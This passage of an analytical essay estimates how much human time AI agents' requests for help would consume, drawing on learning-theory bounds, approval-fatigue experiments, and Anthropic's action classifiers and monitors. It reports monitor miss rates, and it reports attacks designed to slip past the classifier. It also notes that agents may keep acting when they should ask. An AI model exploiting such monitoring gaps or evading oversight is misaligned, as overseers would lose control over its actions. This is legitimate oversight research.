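Even so, the features don't have to represent the danger itself. The CoinRun trigger that asked for help near ledges did very well without detecting the coin. It had learned from the test levels where help tended to be useful. A designer who can't train on real failures needs a signal that works without that knowledge, and none of the signals tested in YRC-Bench worked consistently.

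### No fatal errors, no long runs

An agent in these experiments always gets another chance. In YRC-Bench's LavaGap maze, stepping into the lava kills the agent, but the next episode starts afresh. Danesh and colleagues note that their tests cover only separate episodes. In Fleet-DAgger's simulations, a supervisor can stand a fallen robot back up in five steps. If a coding agent has three attempts and the third succeeds, its score is the same whatever the first two did.

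The samples are also too small to reveal rare disasters. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 of its runs, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%. Showing that a robot has less than a 1% chance of catastrophe over a million steps would take about 300 runs of that length without a catastrophe. Fleet-DAgger ran three simulations per method, each with about a million robot steps.

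KnowNo needs far more labelled data to guarantee such low risks. With N examples, the lowest failure rate it can guarantee without asking every time is 1/(N + 1), or about 1 in 400 for its calibration set. To keep the total risk over 10,000 tasks below 1%, a designer who adds up the risks needs a failure rate of one in a million per task, which takes about a million examples. Ren and colleagues needed an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples, so labelling a million at that rate would take about 3,750 hours.

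The experiments also don't show whether an agent can ask less often as it gains experience. The agents in CoinRun and YRC-Bench don't learn from the expert's actions, so in an unchanging environment their questions increase in proportion to the number of steps. ThriftyDAgger keeps the same 1% target however long it runs, and KnowNo's cut-off stays fixed. In Fleet-DAgger, the number of completed tasks per unit of human time rose during training, but this can happen without any fall in the rate of asking if the robots get better at the task. The safety theorems require a learning agent's total number of questions to grow sublinearly. Testing this would require running the same agent over several much longer horizons and counting its questions.

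## Whether people can supply the answers

Even if the surgical robot passed that test, and the number of questions it asked grew more slowly than its running time, someone would still have to answer them well.

### Hours per million steps

With Plaut and colleagues' 2026 settings, the number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. The table converts this into working time at 30 seconds per answer. For comparison, Ren and colleagues took about 13 seconds to label each single-step example. The fourth column assumes that the robot makes one decision per second and doesn't stop for answers.

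| Dimensions | Queries in 1 million steps | Answering time | People busy at any moment | Horizon at which the robot asks on 1% of steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31,600 | 260 hours | 1 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 830 hours | 3 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 534,000 | 4,400 hours | 16 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 934,000 | 7,800 hours | 28 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

At one decision per second, 10⁴⁴ steps would take about 10²⁶ times the age of the universe. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

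These figures are calculated from the exponent of a worst-case upper bound, so they don't predict how often a real robot would ask. The full bound is also larger by a factor of d + 1/σ + Dⁿ. For a surgeon with a single stiffness threshold and uniform inputs, that factor is 3, which raises the first row to about 95,000 queries and 790 hours. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, Dⁿ alone is 100,000, so the robot could ask on every step and still be within the theorem's bound.

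Other theories give very different totals. Kosoy's agent with two hypotheses has a delegation scale of 490, or about four hours of answers. The imitator's T^(2/3) bound barely limits queries over a million steps, because it allows them on about 99% of steps even with the most favourable prior considered earlier.

If the robot stops while it waits for an answer, it never occupies more than one person, but the run takes longer. A million one-second decisions take 278 hours without waiting. Waiting roughly doubles that with one dimension and raises it to about 4,700 hours with ten, in which case the robot is idle 94% of the time.

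The pace of the task matters as much as the number of questions. If the robot made one decision per minute, a million steps would take almost two years, and the 260 hours in the first row would average about one minute of the surgeon's time per hour.

### What people answer today

Coding agents provide some of the best data on the supply of human answers, because the companies that make them can count how often people step in. When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had to approve each action by default.

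At that time, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. A turn ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so a person typically had to attend to it again in under a minute. The longest turns were getting longer, though, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

People also approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching for trouble.

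Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches a robot and intervenes at will may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never produce that sequence herself. She has to work out where the robot's actions are heading. If the robot instead asks what she would do, she only has to know her own next action.

Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is roughly what one would hope to see as an agent becomes self-sufficient. But the theorems describe a single agent that learns from its mentor's answers, whereas this fall may partly reflect new models, different tasks or more trusting users.

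Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 12% to request missing credentials or access. Users could have supplied some of this information and access in advance, but a user who hands over credentials early gives up a chance to refuse access.

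OpenAI's researchers still intervene in many of the longer tasks they give to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) classifies these tasks by how long a person would need for them. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. This figure doesn't separate help that the agent requested from corrections that the researcher volunteered, and it doesn't measure how long the interventions took. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so each person had about three agents to oversee on average.

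### How good the answers are

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is little evidence of how attentive they are, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were safe.

To separate the two explanations, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

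Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, because testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read. It also explains only part of the failure, since testers let through five in six dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

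The study has obvious weaknesses as evidence about surgeons. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to protect. Someone who stands to lose a production database, or a patient, might read more carefully. The testers also reviewed an action the agent had already proposed, whereas a mentor in the theorems states her own action, which is harder to do without thinking.

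The type of question affects how people respond. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but the difference shows that people don't approve everything the agent proposes.

People can also stop the questions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules were broad enough to approve almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In the theory, the designer chooses the query budget and the mentor always answers, but a real mentor may stop answering an agent that asks too often.

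### A mentor who slips

The safety theorems compare the robot with its mentor, however often the mentor errs. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the surgeon makes a fatal error in one dangerous situation in 100. Her risk is then 10⁻⁵ per step. Over a million steps the risks sum to 10, so she and a robot with zero regret would each have a chance of about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000, of avoiding catastrophe.

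To have a 99% chance of avoiding disaster over a million steps, a person would need a risk of about 10⁻⁸ per step. Confirming this would take about 300 million decisions without a disaster, the same number as for a robot held to that standard. At 30 seconds per decision, that is 2.5 million hours of work.

Fatigue also violates the assumption that the mentor's policy never changes. The robot's memory is permanent, so an answer she gives at the end of a long shift counts as much as one from the start.

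With a fallible mentor, more questions can make the robot less safe. The table uses the earlier trade-off for two dimensions and a million steps, where q queries leave an added risk of about T/q^(3/2), ignoring constants. It also includes a small chance that each answer is a fatal slip. In the third column, that chance is always one in a million. In the last column, it grows in proportion to the number of questions and reaches one in a million at 100,000 questions.

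| Queries | Risk with perfect answers | With a constant slip rate | With a slip rate that rises with load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 30,000 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 300,000 | 0.006 | 0.31 | 0.91 |

If people always answered correctly, the best budget would be the largest the hospital could manage. With a constant slip rate, the total risk is lowest at about 74,000 queries and then rises. When the slip rate increases with load, asking 300,000 questions is almost as dangerous as asking 10,000. The model ignores the damage from reusing a wrong answer, so it probably understates the problem.

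### Staffing 30,000 agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Suppose each agent asked a person one question an hour and each answer took two minutes. Every hour, the agents would need 60,000 minutes of answers, enough to keep 1,000 people busy continuously. If the agents worked around the clock and people worked 40 hours a week, Anthropic would need 4,200 employees to answer them, before allowing for breaks or holidays.

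One question an hour is a modest rate. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If those were all the decisions these agents made, each agent made about 45 an hour, and an agent asking one question an hour would ask about 2% of the time. For one dimension and a horizon of a million steps, Plaut and colleagues' exponent gives a rate of about 3%.

The wait for an answer also depends on how the company organizes the 1,000 people. If each person served a separate group of 30 agents, none of them would have spare time, and agents would often wait several minutes. Two people per group would cut the average wait to about 40 seconds but would require 2,000 people. A single pool of 1,032 people could bring the average wait below one second, assuming that questions arrive at random times. However, someone who takes the next question from a pool of 30,000 agents probably knows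 nothing about the task and may need much longer than two minutes to answer. At ten minutes per answer, the questions would keep 5,000 people busy.

Questions may also arrive together. If a server failure made all 30,000 agents ask at once, 1,000 people would need an hour to answer them.

A thousand people also don't share one policy. If their answers differ in even 1% of situations, no candidate policy matches every answer, and the learner's strong mistake bound no longer holds.

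Anthropic instead relies on automated monitors for most of the checking on its platform. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second reviews the agents' activity afterwards. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that this second monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and sends about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people. With 30,000 agents running all week, people receive about one case per 100,000 agent-hours. Even at half an hour each, these cases would take 25 hours of human time a week. This estimate leaves out the time researchers spend directing the agents.

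### Starting from recordings

If the robot can use recordings of the surgeon's past work, it doesn't have to ask her about everything. Plaut and colleagues suggest this too, but they don't calculate how many questions it would save.

We can estimate the effect in two dimensions from their formulas, again ignoring constants. Suppose the recordings contain a million of the surgeon's decisions, spread evenly over the unit square. Neighbouring situations are then 0.001 apart, so the robot can lower its familiarity threshold from 0.01 to 0.001. With 10,000 random queries over a million steps, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.001. The total risk is at most about 0.1, the same as with 100,000 random queries and the original threshold, so the recordings eliminate about nine-tenths of the live questions.

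Real recordings aren't spread evenly. They contain many ordinary moments from operations that went well and few of the unusual moments the robot would ask about. The number of recorded decisions needed also grows quickly with the number of dimensions, n. In ten dimensions, an even grid with a spacing of 0.1 needs ten billion recorded decisions, or more than 300 years of surgery at one per second.

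The ThriftyDAgger tests also suggest that an hour spent recording demonstrations helps a robot less than an hour spent answering its queries, since the robot that only copied demonstrations did far worse for about the same human effort.

### Sharing answers between agents

Another way to reduce demand is to let one answer serve many agents, as in Fleet-DAgger.

When the bound on queries is sublinear, agents that learn together need fewer queries in total than agents that learn separately. Suppose M agents each run for T steps in an environment with n dimensions. If they learn separately, their queries add up to M × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). If they share one memory and one learner, we can treat them as a single agent with a horizon of M × T, and the total falls by a factor of M^(1/(2n+2)). For 30,000 agents, this factor is about 13 with one dimension, 5.6 with two and 1.6 with ten. With 100 dimensions,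 sharing reduces the total by only 5%.

The gain in safety is larger. With two dimensions and the 2026 settings, each separate agent adds a risk of about 0.1 over a million steps, so we would expect up to 3,000 catastrophes across 30,000 agents. A single agent with the combined horizon would use a much smaller threshold, and the total risk for the fleet would be about 0.02.

This calculation treats the agents as if they acted one after another. When thousands act at once, many can meet the same unfamiliar situation before anyone has answered the first question about it. A shared memory also spreads errors, so one wrong answer from the surgeon could mislead all 30,000 robots instead of one.

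### Asking in batches

Before answering a question, a person has to understand the situation. If that takes 90 seconds and answering takes another 30, ten separate questions about one operation take 20 minutes. Asking all ten at once takes six and a half minutes, because the person only has to understand the operation once.

In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, the robot uses the answers to random queries in familiar situations only for training, so a person can answer those queries in batches. With two dimensions, two actions and the 2026 settings, about 100,000 of the 120,000 queries are random, so the surgeon could answer about five-sixths of all queries at the end of the day.

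The proof assumes that each answer arrives before the next step. If the robot collects ten random queries and sends them together, the learner may make the same mistake on all ten before it sees the first correction. In the worst case, both the number of mistakes and the bound on the added risk grow tenfold.

Approving a plan is also a form of batching, since one decision covers many later actions. The 39% rejection rate suggests that Claude Code's users do consider plans. But they approve a plan before the agent acts on it, so the plan can't settle what to do in unfamiliar situations that arise along the way.

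### Asking only about irreversible actions

An agent doesn't need a mentor to prevent errors it can undo. Ordinary learning, with sublinear regret, is enough for those decisions, and the agent can save its questions for decisions where an error would be irreversible.

Asking only about irreversible actions could save a great deal of time in software. Anthropic classified a random sample of 998,481 actions that agents took through its public interface for developers, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Answering questions about those roughly 8,000 actions would take about 67 hours at 30 seconds each. If the same share applied to the 30,000 internal agents and their 45 decisions an hour, questions about irreversible actions would occupy about 360 people instead of 1,000.

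The agent has to recognise which actions are irreversible. If it overlooks one in 100, it will take about 80 of the 8,000 without asking. Anthropic's figure comes from Claude's own classification of single actions, and the company says it cannot reconstruct how those actions combine into longer sequences. A series of steps that are each easy to undo may still lead to a state from which the agent cannot recover.

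The share also depends on the work. Nearly half of the sampled actions were software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. A surgeon can't undo a cut, so a surgical robot would avoid few questions by asking only about irreversible actions.

A designer can make more actions reversible by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside damage. In the article on auto mode's design, Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The people who set up the sandbox then take over some of the mentor's work.

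### Letting a model answer first

An automated mentor can handle most questions and leave the rest to people. Claude Code's auto mode, the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026, works roughly this way. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

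When Anthropic gave this classifier the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had seen, it blocked 937, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those 937. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers refused only 6, or about 5%. Adding a human reviewer behind the classifier in that experiment would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

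Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

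A classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous actions divides the risk by about nine. If an agent proposes a catastrophic action once in a million steps on average, its chance of completing a million steps without a catastrophe rises from 37% without the classifier to about 90% with it. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions raises that chance only to 42%. To reach 99% with the classifier, the agent would have to propose catastrophic actions no more than about once in 11 million steps.

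That calculation assumes that the classifier's misses are independent of the agent's errors. A checking model similar to the agent may overlook the same dangers. Attackers can also search for whatever the classifier misses. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that these aren't the miss rates on ordinary traffic, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

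A blocked action also teaches the agent less than a mentor's answer does, because it shows only that one action was unacceptable, not what the mentor would have done. If the model supplies the action, the theorems apply with the model as the mentor, and low regret means only that the agent does nearly as well as that model. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

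### How much the worst case exaggerates

Real tasks are usually more regular than the theorems require. A camera image contains many values, but the images a surgical robot captures may vary in only a few important ways. If they all lie near a two-dimensional surface inside a 100-dimensional space, the largest number of images that can all be more than ε apart grows only as 1/ε², not as 1/ε¹⁰⁰. With a threshold and random-query rate chosen to match, the second row of the first table, 830 hours, would then apply instead of the last.

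The experiments support this more hopeful view of demand. The imitator in the travel-agency simulation and the surgical robot that routed a cable both did well with help on only a few percent of their decisions. Neither test ran long enough to measure how often rare disasters happen, but both show how loose the bounds can be.

Low rates of asking are weaker evidence when they come from deployed agents. As with HiL-Bench's models, an agent that rarely interrupts its user may be failing to notice what it doesn't know. Anthropic says that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that never stops to ask may misread what the user wanted. A fall from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3 could mean that the agent improved or that it more often continued when it shouldn't have.

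The hours of human time look manageable for a task with few relevant dimensions, especially if many robots share the answers. The evidence on the quality of those answers is less encouraging, because recordings, batches and shared memories reduce the number of answers needed but don't make them more reliable. A robot that asks its surgeon ten questions a day may get more careful answers than one that asks a thousand. But in Anthropic's experiment, even people who had seen few prompts approved most of the dangerous commands.
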